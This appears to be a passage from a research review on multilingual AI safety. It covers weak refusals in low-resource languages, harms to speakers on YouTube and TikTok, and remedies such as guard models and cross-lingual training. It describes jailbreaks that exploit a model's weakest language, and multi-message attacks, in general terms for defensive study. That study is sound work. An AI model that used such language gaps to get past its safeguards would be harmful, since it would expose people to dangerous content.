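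The information that leads a model to refuse may also be in a different layer than in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) studied a larger Qwen model in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In Belarusian, the refusal direction closely matched the English one. In Bashkir and Tajik, it was almost unrelated at the layer that worked best for English, but the match was closer at later layers for Bashkir and earlier ones for Tajik. Adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from about 90% to just over 40% in the other two languages. The requests were machine-translated and no native speakers checked them, so some of the difference could come from bad translations.

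*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* found almost none of the English signal in Swahili and Amharic in a Qwen2.5 model, while Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless requests in both languages. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference, since Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 of Qwen2.5 and the other study used layer 16. The difference is more likely to come from the requests, or from whether English alone or ten languages were used to find the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

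In many low-resource languages, models most likely detect danger but often don't respond strongly enough to refuse, and they distinguish less finely between harmful and harmless requests. In the languages they handle worst, they may not detect the danger at all. A developer could find out which problem a model has by training a classifier on its internal states in the target language and including harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the classifier works but the model doesn't refuse harmful requests, adjusting the refusal threshold might be enough. If the classifier fails, the model probably needs to learn the language better.

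Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Results for larger open models vary. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful answers in seven languages when it replied without opening a web page. Under the same conditions, Gemma-4-31B gave harmful answers 1.7% to 24.5% of the time, depending on the language. Outside researchers can't examine the internal states of closed models such as Grok, which fails more often in English than in other languages. None of these explanations accounts for Grok's results, because under all of them refusal should be most reliable in English.

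## Who is harmed by the gap, and who tests for it before release?

When protection is weak in a language, its speakers may see harmful content that English users are spared, filters may remove their harmless posts, and attackers may use the language to harm people who don't speak it. There is evidence of all three harms, but few studies of real cases include the comparison with English needed to show how much of the harm the language gap causes. Testing before release is mostly left to developers, and the main European rules don't specify which languages to include.

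The table separates things that happened to real users from failures that researchers produced in a test, and both from conclusions that nobody has checked directly:

| Harm | Documented events | Test results | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers see harmful content | Harmless Amharic searches led to sexual videos | Chatbots rejected prejudice less clearly in Persian than in English | English users would have seen less |
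| Speakers are wrongly silenced | Users of four languages report removals, but nobody checked which were mistakes | Filters flag harmless posts that resemble hate speech | It happens more often than in English |
| Attackers use the weakest language | TikTok users exploited weak moderation of Amharic to spread hate | Chatbots often refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages | Someone has come to harm because a chatbot answered an attacker in such a language |

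### Harmful content in Amharic and Persian

The most detailed record of the first harm is a study of YouTube. For *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, Nigatu and Raji (2024) interviewed 15 women who speak Amharic, an Ethiopian language with over 25 million native speakers. The women had come across sexual videos while looking for films, music or literature, and one had been searching for a religious song before her morning prayers. Some had also seen graphic violence and ethnic hate speech.

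Nigatu and Raji then ran their own YouTube searches, using harmless Amharic phrases in both the Ge'ez script and Latin letters. For 17 of 31 phrases in Ge'ez, the first 50 results included at least one sexual video that broke YouTube's rules. For 19 of 31 in Latin letters, they included at least two. The search that returned the most such videos, 12 out of 50, was for the name of a children's show.

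The study can't show how common such results are. Nigatu and Raji started from popular searches but added harmless tags found on the offending videos, which made them more likely to find others like them. They also ran no searches in another language for comparison, because they wanted to describe the harm, not measure a gap. One of the women said that explicit words are censored in English but not in Amharic, an impression worth testing.

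YouTube reported that 9 to 10 of every 10,000 views in the second quarter of 2023 were of content that broke its rules, but it is unclear which languages this covers. An overall average could hide a serious problem in a smaller language. If one view in 1,000 were of an Amharic video, and 5% of those views were of videos that broke the rules, they would add only half a rule-breaking view per 10,000 to the overall figure.

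The most serious cases involve violence. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a human rights assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. It also cites an Amnesty International report on the war in northern Ethiopia. Amnesty found that Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans, while its algorithms spread that content further. Both failures occurred in places whose languages the platforms served badly. But the violence had many causes, and neither finding shows that a better classifier would have prevented it.

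Harm in individual cases is also hard to attribute to the gap. *The untold impacts of online abuse on Ethiopian women*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, describes a campaigner for gender equality who fled Ethiopia after online hate and death threats. The Centre's researchers labeled more than 17,000 YouTube and TikTok comments in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrinya and English. One of the four languages is English, so poor moderation of Ethiopian languages can explain only part of the abuse. Thakur likewise found that women who post in Quechua, a group of indigenous Andean languages, face abuse tied to both their gender and their race.

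TikTok claimed to moderate content in over 70 languages, including Amharic, according to The Star's *Online threats in Ethiopia reveal content moderation failures* (2025). A journalism professor at Jimma University in Ethiopia disputed this and described extremely violent material on the platform, some of it streamed live. Both accounts could be true, because a platform can employ moderators for a language and still miss a great deal of harmful content in it.

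The evidence on chatbots comes from tests. In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in English and Persian. Its report, *Lost in Translation*, has the same title as the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2023 report on language models. The ADL put eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, asking each one ten times in each language. All four models did less to name and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English.

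Gemini, for example, usually identified the word "Jewlike" as an antisemitic slur in English, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and rarely mentioned antisemitism. The Persian answers were also less informative. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. When asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini mentioned American casualties in English, but in Persian it described what the United States would probably do if a war broke out.

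The missing links and outdated facts are the firmest findings, because no translation error could produce them. The findings about tone are weaker, because ADL staff read the Persian answers in machine translation and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. The ADL also says it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. It gives no rates, so readers can't tell how large the difference was in each chatbot. The size of the test is uncertain too, because the ADL reports 800 answers, but asking four chatbots eight questions ten times each in two languages would produce 640.

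### Removals and false alarms

Evidence that filters silence speakers comes partly from users' own accounts. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, surveyed 562 frequent social media users for the Center for Democracy and Technology. Overall, 41% said that a platform had removed or restricted something they had posted:

| Language | Reported a removal or restriction |
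|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% |
| Quechua | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic (Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) | 41.4% |
| Swahili | 22.4% |

The survey asked people about their experiences but did not check whether the removed posts had broken the rules, so these figures do not measure wrongful removal. It also included no English speakers for comparison. Two-thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost content thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions. Among Swahili speakers, the main explanation was that they had violated the platform's standards.

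A low removal rate can also be a sign of poor moderation. Swahili speakers reported the fewest removals, but about three-quarters of them were worried about the spread of hate speech. Platforms may be treating their posts more fairly, or they may be missing more of the posts that should come down. The removal rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, just as a single score can't show whether a chatbot is safe or has failed to understand a request.

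TikTok also removes some videos because its rules differ by country, not because it misreads the language. Its moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to remove videos about khat, a mild stimulant that people chew, if the videos came from Tanzania, but could leave them up if they came from Kenya, where people also speak Swahili. Better language technology would not bring the Tanzanian videos back.

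Human moderators make many of the mistakes that users blame on algorithms. Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave 25 to 36 seconds for each item over seven hours of reviewing. Tunisians review posts in Gulf Arabic, and Kenyans handle most of the Swahili from Tanzania. In the Tamil study, moderators received posts machine-translated into English and were not told the original language.

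Company policies can also fail in translation. One platform's rules reached Quechua moderators by way of Spanish, and the moderators left up some abusive posts because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule. Tamil speakers said that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American policies don't list caste as a protected characteristic. In both cases, a moderator may understand the post and still have no grounds for removing it.

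A related difficulty for automated filters is that the same words can be harmless or hateful. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study based on interviews with AI experts who work on moderation in these four languages, gives the example of a popular Swahili song whose title means "I am not told what to do". People had adopted the phrase to spread hatred. A filter will either remove posts by fans of the song if it blocks the phrase or miss the abuse if it allows it.

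*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* measured both kinds of mistake in five open systems and 11 languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences. The harmless ones resemble hate speech, for example because they quote it in order to condemn it. The hateful ones contain no slurs or swear words. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless sentences wrongly flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful sentences missed. The keyword list is the simplest of the five systems, and the other two shown are guard models:

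| Language | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 / 100.0 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The two guard models wrongly flagged harmless sentences about as often in English as in the other languages, but how often they missed hateful sentences varied more by language. On these results, speakers of Arabic and romanized Hindi are clearly less protected than English speakers, though there is little sign that they are silenced more.

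A test that counted only wrongful flags would be misleading. The keyword list never flags a sentence of Hindi written in Latin letters, whether harmless or hateful, because its Hindi words are in Devanagari script. Such a test would make the list look perfectly fair to people who write Hindi this way. Qwen3Guard also made its fewest wrongful flags in romanized Hindi, where it missed 77% of the hate.

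These percentages do not describe ordinary posts. If 50 of every 1,000 harmless posts resemble hate speech, and a filter flags 60% of those 50 and none of the rest, it flags 30 posts, or 3% of the harmless posts. That would still be serious for people who discuss racism or report abuse, because their posts are the most likely to resemble hate speech.

The test has other limits. Most of the 11 languages are high-resource. The guard models are meant to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and nobody removed a real post because of these results. Employees of Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems, co-wrote the paper, although the test did not include the company's products.

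The clearest evidence that filters silence some groups more than others comes from dialects of English. The paper cites earlier research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers learned this partly from human annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. English has more data than any other language, so collecting more text will not by itself prevent this bias.

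### When the attacker chooses the language

The third harm arises because attackers can pick any language the system accepts, while most users stay with one or two. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests in each of ten languages and to 30% in an eleventh. The average across all eleven is 4.5%, but an attacker who picks the weakest language gets harmful answers to 30% of requests.

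Lent and colleagues conclude that a language system is only as secure as its weakest link. They draw on Yong, Menghini and Bach's argument, from a 2023 test of GPT-4, that poor technology for a small language used to harm mainly its speakers, who had to do without good tools, but that once the same model serves everyone, its weakness in that language can endanger people anywhere. Lent and colleagues also cite early research suggesting that multilingual models are more vulnerable than English-only ones to hidden triggers and to attacks that reconstruct private text from the numbers that represent it inside a model.

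The study of Amharic on YouTube is cited as evidence that people already exploit weak language technology. The channels it describes did take advantage of poor moderation, but they mostly targeted Amharic speakers. The study therefore supports the older concern about harm to a language's speakers better than the newer one about harm to everyone else.

A case from TikTok fits the newer argument. *Hidden hate* (2025), by ISD, a research organization that monitors extremism, documents 134 comments by users who exploited the platform's weak moderation of Amharic, mostly to spread hate speech and insults. The comments appeared in European-language discussions between May and August 2024 and most often targeted ethnic, racial and national groups. ISD reported 16 of the worst to TikTok, which replied about 11 and agreed to act on 5.

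The practice is documented, but ISD describes it as limited to a small number of users and found the comments by chance while collecting other material. ISD also did not submit complaints about similar comments without the Amharic, so the low removal rate may partly reflect a complaints system that handles all hate speech badly.

For chatbots, more has to happen before a failure found in testing causes harm. An attacker must get an answer, the answer must be correct and useful, and the attacker must be able to read or translate it. Models that handle a language poorly often fail to give a correct and useful answer. Using that language must also get the attacker something that is harder to get in English. In Marx and Dunaiski's test of commercial models, attacks spread over several messages worked more than half the time in English, so an attacker had little need for another language.

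That objection weakens as developers block other routes of attack. If a company blocks most attacks in English but leaves one language untouched, that language becomes more useful to attackers. The danger of a cross-lingual gap therefore depends on the system's other defenses, and can grow even if the unsafe response rate in the weak language stays the same.

### Testing a language without asking its speakers

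Measuring these weaknesses requires attacking systems in the languages concerned. Lent and colleagues point out that two research traditions disagree about whose permission researchers need to do this. In cybersecurity, this depends on who runs the system, and the software's users have no say. Testers need permission to probe another company's servers, but they may generally take apart software on their own computers, even if its license forbids this.

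Researchers who work on low-resource languages increasingly ask for the community's consent. Many of these languages belong to people from whom outsiders have taken material while giving little back. A study that uses such a language only to show that a chatbot can be broken may treat the language as a mere tool and leave its speakers with a published weakness. But while researchers wait for consent, speakers stay exposed to attackers, who don't ask for it. Lent and colleagues describe this conflict without claiming to resolve it, and say security research has largely ignored it.

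The first practical difficulty is consent, because no organization can agree to a test on behalf of some 80 million Swahili speakers, who live in several countries and hold differing views. A small indigenous community may have representatives who can, but some members may still want a test that others oppose.

Some researchers have found workable, though weaker, substitutes for permission from everyone who speaks a language. Elswah and colleagues worked with organizations in Tunisia, Kenya, India and Peru, which reviewed their work and put them in touch with moderators and language activists. Nigatu is a native speaker of Amharic, and the women in Nigatu's study gave written and spoken consent and were paid. These steps protect participants and help researchers avoid mistakes.

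Researchers who find a weakness also have to decide when and how to publish it. In cybersecurity, researchers usually tell a company about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 papers and found none that mentioned doing this, and about half didn't discuss ethics at all. Even with a warning, a company may need much longer to fix a language gap than an ordinary software bug. Shen and colleagues, for example, found that training Llama 2 on equal numbers of translated safety examples in each language did not close the gap. Researchers can reduce the risk of misuse by reporting how large a weakness is and leaving out the requests that exploited it.

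The case for waiting is weaker when a developer wants to test its own product than when outsiders want to publish an attack. A developer that releases a chatbot able to answer in Hausa exposes Hausa speakers to its mistakes, usually without asking them. Testing it privately before release adds little risk, provided that the native speakers who do the testing know what they will be reading and are paid fairly.

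### What developers report

Few developers say they test the safety of their models in many languages. In May 2025, Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Developers had published a technical report or system card for 24 of these models. Twenty of the 24 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

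The count includes only tests that companies disclosed, and some may have run tests they didn't describe. It also doesn't measure quality, since a developer could be counted among the five for a thorough study of 20 languages or a brief check of three. Yong and colleagues consider work by Meta, Cohere and OpenAI serious but limited in scope.

Developers also tend to test the languages they deliberately trained the model to use. Models learn other languages from stray text in their training data, and may answer in them even if the developer doesn't list them as supported. Safety depends on all the languages a model can answer in, because a user or an attacker can try any of them. A company that excludes unsupported languages from its tests needs to check that the model can't give useful harmful answers in them.

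A general safety score can't fill this gap. For instance, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 summarizes the model's single-request results as a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and few refusals of harmless ones. This summary doesn't show how the model behaves in Hausa.

Developers could also draw on people who already know these languages. Elswah and colleagues found that researchers in the Global South had collected datasets in local dialects, often with help from students and friends, and built tools to improve moderation. Many of these researchers felt that technology companies ignored their work. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) describes similar projects at universities in Pretoria, Nairobi and Addis Ababa, but calls the effort scattered and underfunded.

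Governments have started testing for the gap. Singapore led the ten-language test reported by Vij and colleagues, which brought together members of the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Both of the open models they tested were already public, so the results could not influence whether or how the models were released. Most of the academic and commercial tests of chatbots also took place after release, when users had already met the problems.

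### What is binding

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading AI companies made commitments that included stronger evaluation across languages and cultures. The commitments are voluntary, so companies can legally continue to test mainly in English.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risk of serious harm on a large scale. Neither the act nor the accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, lists the languages they must test in. The developer therefore makes the initial choice of languages, though a regulator could argue that testing only in English is inadequate for a model that works in 50 languages.

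These rules also cover some harms better than others. The code concentrates on dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, as does the Frontier Model Forum's brief on multilingual evaluation. The code gives developers a reason to test a low-resource language if an attacker could use that language to get such help. It largely leaves out harms such as a hateful or misleading answer to an Amharic speaker's everyday question.

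Social media platforms have more specific duties under another European law, the Digital Services Act. The largest ones must consider linguistic differences when they assess the risks of their services. Platforms must also give users reasons for removing their posts. Global Voices argues that a system can't explain a removal properly if it can't identify the language of the post, and that this duty already protects speakers of African languages in Europe. The duty does little for people who use the same platforms in Africa, and a platform might formally comply by sending a standard message that names the broken rule.

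Legal duties haven't guaranteed good results even in Europe. ISD reported the 16 comments to TikTok through the form that the act requires for illegal content. TikTok decided to leave six of them up, and five of those contained explicit calls for genocide.

The largest platforms must also publish how many moderators work in each official language of the European Union. In YouTube's report for two weeks in 2023, 89.2% of its moderators worked in English, and only 363 worked in a language other than English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German or Italian. Amharic is not an official EU language, so the report does not show how many moderators can read it.

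## What narrows the gap?

Several remedies make chatbots and filters safer in low-resource languages, and some need only about 100 machine-translated examples per language. But the evidence comes mostly from small open models. Few of the tests include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it is often unclear how much over-refusal a remedy causes. Attacks that alter spelling or wording need other defenses, such as the adversarial training that partly protected the Arabic classifiers.

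### Translating into English before checking

The simplest remedy is to translate each request into English and have an English safety classifier check the translation. This needs no safety data in the user's language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which this approach detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

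The classifier can't detect harm that disappears in translation, as happened in MultiJail's Bengali version of the hot-wiring question. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite research in which safety systems missed some culturally specific harms because translation had changed their meaning.

Machine translation may not work at all for some languages. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) machine-translated conversations from English into 11 African languages. Automatic quality scores averaged at least 92% in ten of the languages but 0.4% in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, which they then dropped. The Tumbuka translations may be better than their score suggests, because the language model that scored them may also be poor at Tumbuka.

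A related trick is to have the chatbot itself answer in English. *English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MultiJail requests in low-resource languages. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 18.8% to 2.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.0% to 4.1% for a small DeepSeek model. Some of the unsuccessful requests may have failed only because the models misunderstood them. A user who doesn't read English would also need a translation of the answer.

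Translating text into English before classifying it can protect speakers of languages that are missing from all safety data, if a program can translate those languages well. But it can't correct the English classifier's mistakes, such as PolyGuard's many false alarms on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech.

### Guard models that read many languages

A multilingual guard model checks the request in its original language. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that both rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that its models match or beat other open and commercial detectors on many benchmarks.

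Most such comparisons use the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and researchers often multiply the result by 100. Suppose that 50 of 100 texts are harmful and a guard model flags 40 texts, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 67. A model that flags all 100 texts has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which also gives an F1 score of 67, although it is useless as a filter.

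Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models in ten African languages. They started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, had written for an earlier project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Other models then wrote two conversations, one in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one. The guard's task is to flag the second kind. These are some of the F1 scores:

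| Model | Type | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | Guard with fixed categories | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard with fixed categories | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Guard with fixed categories | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard with fixed categories | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 |
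| CultureGuard 8B | Guard with fixed categories | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Guard that applies given rules | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Guard that applies given rules | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| gpt-oss 20B | General | 98.48 | 81.36 | 75.36 |
| gpt-oss 120B | General | 94.24 | 80.25 | 64.61 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | General | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |

NeMoGuard's score of 1.41 means it caught fewer than 1 in 100 of the conversations that broke the rules, unless nearly everything it flagged was a false alarm. Since about half of the conversations break the rules, a program that flagged every conversation would score about 67. When everything was in African languages, none of the guard models with fixed categories scored clearly higher than that.

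PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard scored below 67 even in English, so language explains only part of their failure. Another probable cause is that their fixed categories don't match the rules. One set of rules, for instance, deals with the belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm, which a filter built to catch threats or hate could easily miss.

The pairs of gpt-oss models allow a fairer comparison, because both versions can apply rules they are given. The results are mixed, although Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that large general models consistently beat specialized ones. With everything in African languages, the specialized version was 3 points better at the smaller size and 13 points worse at the larger one. With English rules, it was slightly better at both sizes. Safety training therefore doesn't always make a model worse in other languages, but an English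 score doesn't guarantee that the model will work in them.

In the last two columns, six of the seven general models did better when the rules stayed in English, so developers have little reason to translate a safety policy for the model's use. The English column suggests how much translating the conversation could help. For gpt-oss 20B with English rules, a perfect translation would raise the score from 81 to 98, though real translations would gain less. These results come from machine-translated conversations, of which native speakers checked only 20 in each of four languages.

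*AfriGuard* also found that general models beat most guard models in ten African languages. It used a weighted F1 score, which averages the scores for safe and unsafe requests, so guessing scores about 50. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53 or less. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general model with extra training in African languages, scored 90.6. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while most other guard models tended to flag harmless ones.

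A guard model's settings also affect how many harmless texts it flags. Qwen3Guard labels some texts "controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode treats as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). In the hate-speech test from *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 40–50% of harmless texts that resembled hate speech in ten of the 11 languages when only "unsafe" verdicts counted. It flagged 78–85% when "controversial" verdicts counted too.

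Good benchmark results can hide these problems. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), another developer's paper, reports that the 8B Qwen3Guard had F1 scores of about 92 in English, 88 in Arabic and 75 in Indonesian on RTP-LX, the test of toxic language. Yet the same model missed 63% of Arabic hate speech that contained no slurs or swear words. A developer should therefore test a guard model on harmful text without obvious keywords and on harmless text that looks harmful.

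### Training a model to copy its English behavior

Translation and guard models leave the chatbot itself unchanged. Developers who can retrain the chatbot can try to transfer what it has already learned in English. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, do this by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. For a harmful request x with a safe answer s and an unsafe answer u, they define the reward gap as

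RG = log P(s | x) / |s| − log P(u | x) / |u|.

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and |s| and |u| are the answers' lengths in tokens. Unsafe answers are often longer, and every extra token makes an answer less probable, so comparing answers without dividing by length would distort the result.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. Since e^1.58 is about 4.9, a typical token of the safe answer was nearly five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe answer in English. In Bengali, it was only 4% more probable. MPO raises the gap in the other languages to the English level:

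1. Take 100 harmful English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine-translate them into the other languages.
2. Calculate the English gap for each request with the original model. These values are the targets.
3. Train the model to reduce the penalty (β × RG − target)², where RG is the gap for the translated request and β is a scaling constant.
4. Add a second penalty for changes in the model's internal state when it reads the English requests, so that it keeps its abilities in English.

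With β at 1, a target of 1.6 and a Bengali gap of 0.1, the penalty is (1.6 − 0.1)², or 2.25. The model can reduce the penalty by making the safe Bengali answer more probable and the unsafe one less probable. When the gap reaches 1.1, the penalty falls to 0.25.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with DPO, a standard method that trains a model to prefer the safe answers but has no English targets. The table shows the percentage of harmful MultiJail requests that each model did not properly refuse:

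| Model | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| with DPO | 6.4 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| with MPO | 2.2 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5 | 14.6 | 20.3 | 14.6 |
| with DPO | 2.2 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 13.3 |
| with MPO | 0.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 | 7.9 |

MPO reduced the gap between Bengali and English from 35 to 10 points for Llama, but only from 18 to 16 points for Gemma. The method depends on the model already being fairly safe in one language. When Zhao and colleagues used Llama's Bengali gaps as the targets, the average failure rate over six languages rose from 31.9% to 58.2%. Copying English behavior would therefore be a poor choice for a model such as Grok, which often does worst in English.

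A model that refused every request would score zero in this table, the best possible result. The trained models clearly did not do this, because their average scores on general knowledge, mathematics and conversation in six other languages stayed about the same or improved. But those tests would probably not reveal whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer program. The MultiJail results also cover only languages that were in the training data, so they don't show whether other languages benefit.

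Zhang, Guo and colleagues avoid translating the harmful requests used in training. They keep each request in English, put an instruction such as "Please answer in Swahili" in front of it, and train the model to reply with a standard refusal in Swahili. Adding another language therefore requires only an instruction naming that language and a refusal written in it.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested the idea that an English request activates the refusal behaviour a model has already learned. They looked at the 40 tokens that Llama 3 8B ranked as most likely to come next. In low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese, English refusal words such as "sorry" appeared among these tokens about four times as often when the request was in English as when it was translated. Training on English requests also changed the model's parameters less than training on translated ones, which should help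 it keep its other abilities.

The trained models blocked more than 99% of MultiJail's 3,150 harmful requests, although their training had included harmful requests only in English. At most 31 requests succeeded. Even if all 31 were among the 945 requests in the three low-resource languages, the failure rate there would be about 3%.

The models kept about 95% of their performance on multiple-choice exams. Exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so this result, like MPO's, doesn't show whether the models wrongly refuse harmless requests. The training examples all end in a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse too readily when someone asks for an answer in Swahili. It is also uncertain whether the training helps with languages that had no refusals in the training data.

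*Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) optimizes a safety instruction that is sent with every request, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. It reports some benefit in languages that were not used to develop the instruction.

Safety training can also make a model less useful or less safe. Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on model-generated multilingual safety examples, which reduced its rate of unsafe responses to plain requests by about 6 points but made it less useful. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. According to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, this raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points because the smaller models learned from ambiguous refusals,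 and removing these examples reduced the damage. The review also cites evidence that training a model on a new language can weaken its safety even if all the new text is harmless, so developers should repeat their safety tests after adding a language.

### Detectors that ignore the language

A classifier trained on several languages can group requests by language instead of by intent. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector to group them by intent. They started with 540 English prompts, half ordinary and half written to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A language model translated these into ten other languages, including Tamil, Burmese and Swahili, and back into English. The team kept a translation only if it preserved the meaning and, for harmful prompts, still produced a harmful answer.

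The detector turns each prompt into a list of 128 numbers, and a similarity score between −1 and 1 shows how closely two lists match. Contrastive training makes harmful prompts similar to one another in every language, and dissimilar to harmless ones. Take a harmful Tamil prompt, with similarity a to a harmful Swahili prompt and b to a harmless Tamil one. If these are the only prompts in the comparison, the penalty is

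−log[e^(a/0.1) / (e^(a/0.1) + e^(b/0.1))].

Before training, the two Tamil prompts may be closer because they share a language. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, the penalty is 4.02. If training reverses these values, so that the two harmful prompts are closer, the penalty drops to 0.02.

The best version of the detector had an F1 score of 98.5 over English and the ten other languages. Without the translated examples it scored 19.1, so training on English alone didn't teach it to ignore which language a prompt was in. The 98.5 somewhat overstates its performance, because it was the highest score in 20 rounds of training, measured on the test prompts themselves. Two rounds later the score was 91.1. The average over five repetitions of the experiment was 97.3.

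Languages absent from training benefited. When Jiang and colleagues trained the detector without one language at a time and tested it on that language, the average F1 score was 97.1. The lowest was 87.7 for Burmese, where the detector missed 5 of 30 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2 of 30 harmless ones. With only 30 prompts of each kind, a single mistake changes the error rate for that kind by more than 3 percentage points.

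Checking the translations seems to have reduced false alarms. Based on the published precision and recall, a detector trained on unchecked translations flagged about 17 of the 330 harmless test prompts, while the best version flagged one. The first detector's F1 score of 96.7 was within the range of the five repetitions, so the checks may not have improved the overall result much.

General models caught nearly all the harmful prompts without special training, but they raised more false alarms than the small detector. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each prompt was safe, it caught 99.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless ones. The small detector looks better on this test, but its task is easier than a general safety filter's because prompts written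 to bypass safeguards tend to look unusual. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch plain harmful requests.

### Text from native speakers

All of these remedies can use data first written in English. Native speakers can add questions that people in their country would ask, in the words they would use. For *AlbanianLLMSafety*, native speakers wrote 2,951 short prompts in 11 categories, including dangerous health advice, unsafe family situations and academic pressure. They wrote some prompts as a vulnerable young person would and others as someone with bad intentions would.

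Prompts written by native speakers can still have gaps in coverage. The Albanian prompts use only the standard language, not slang or regional dialects, which people may use more often to express some harms. IndoSafety covers more of the ways people speak because it includes regional languages. Neither dataset has matching harmless requests, so developers need another source to measure over-refusal.

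Some evidence suggests that native data works better than translated data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a moderation system for Singapore that uses text in Singlish, a local variety of English mixed with other languages, and local categories of harm. It beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and adding simple translations to its training data made it worse. They also report that CultureGuard, trained on culturally adapted examples that native speakers had checked, did better outside English than models trained on translated data. But a language model wrote those examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of native authorship.

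CultureGuard reportedly also worked in languages it wasn't trained on. But in the test by Abdullahi and colleagues, it scored 86.8 in English and only 67.0 in the African languages, which is about what a system would score by flagging everything.

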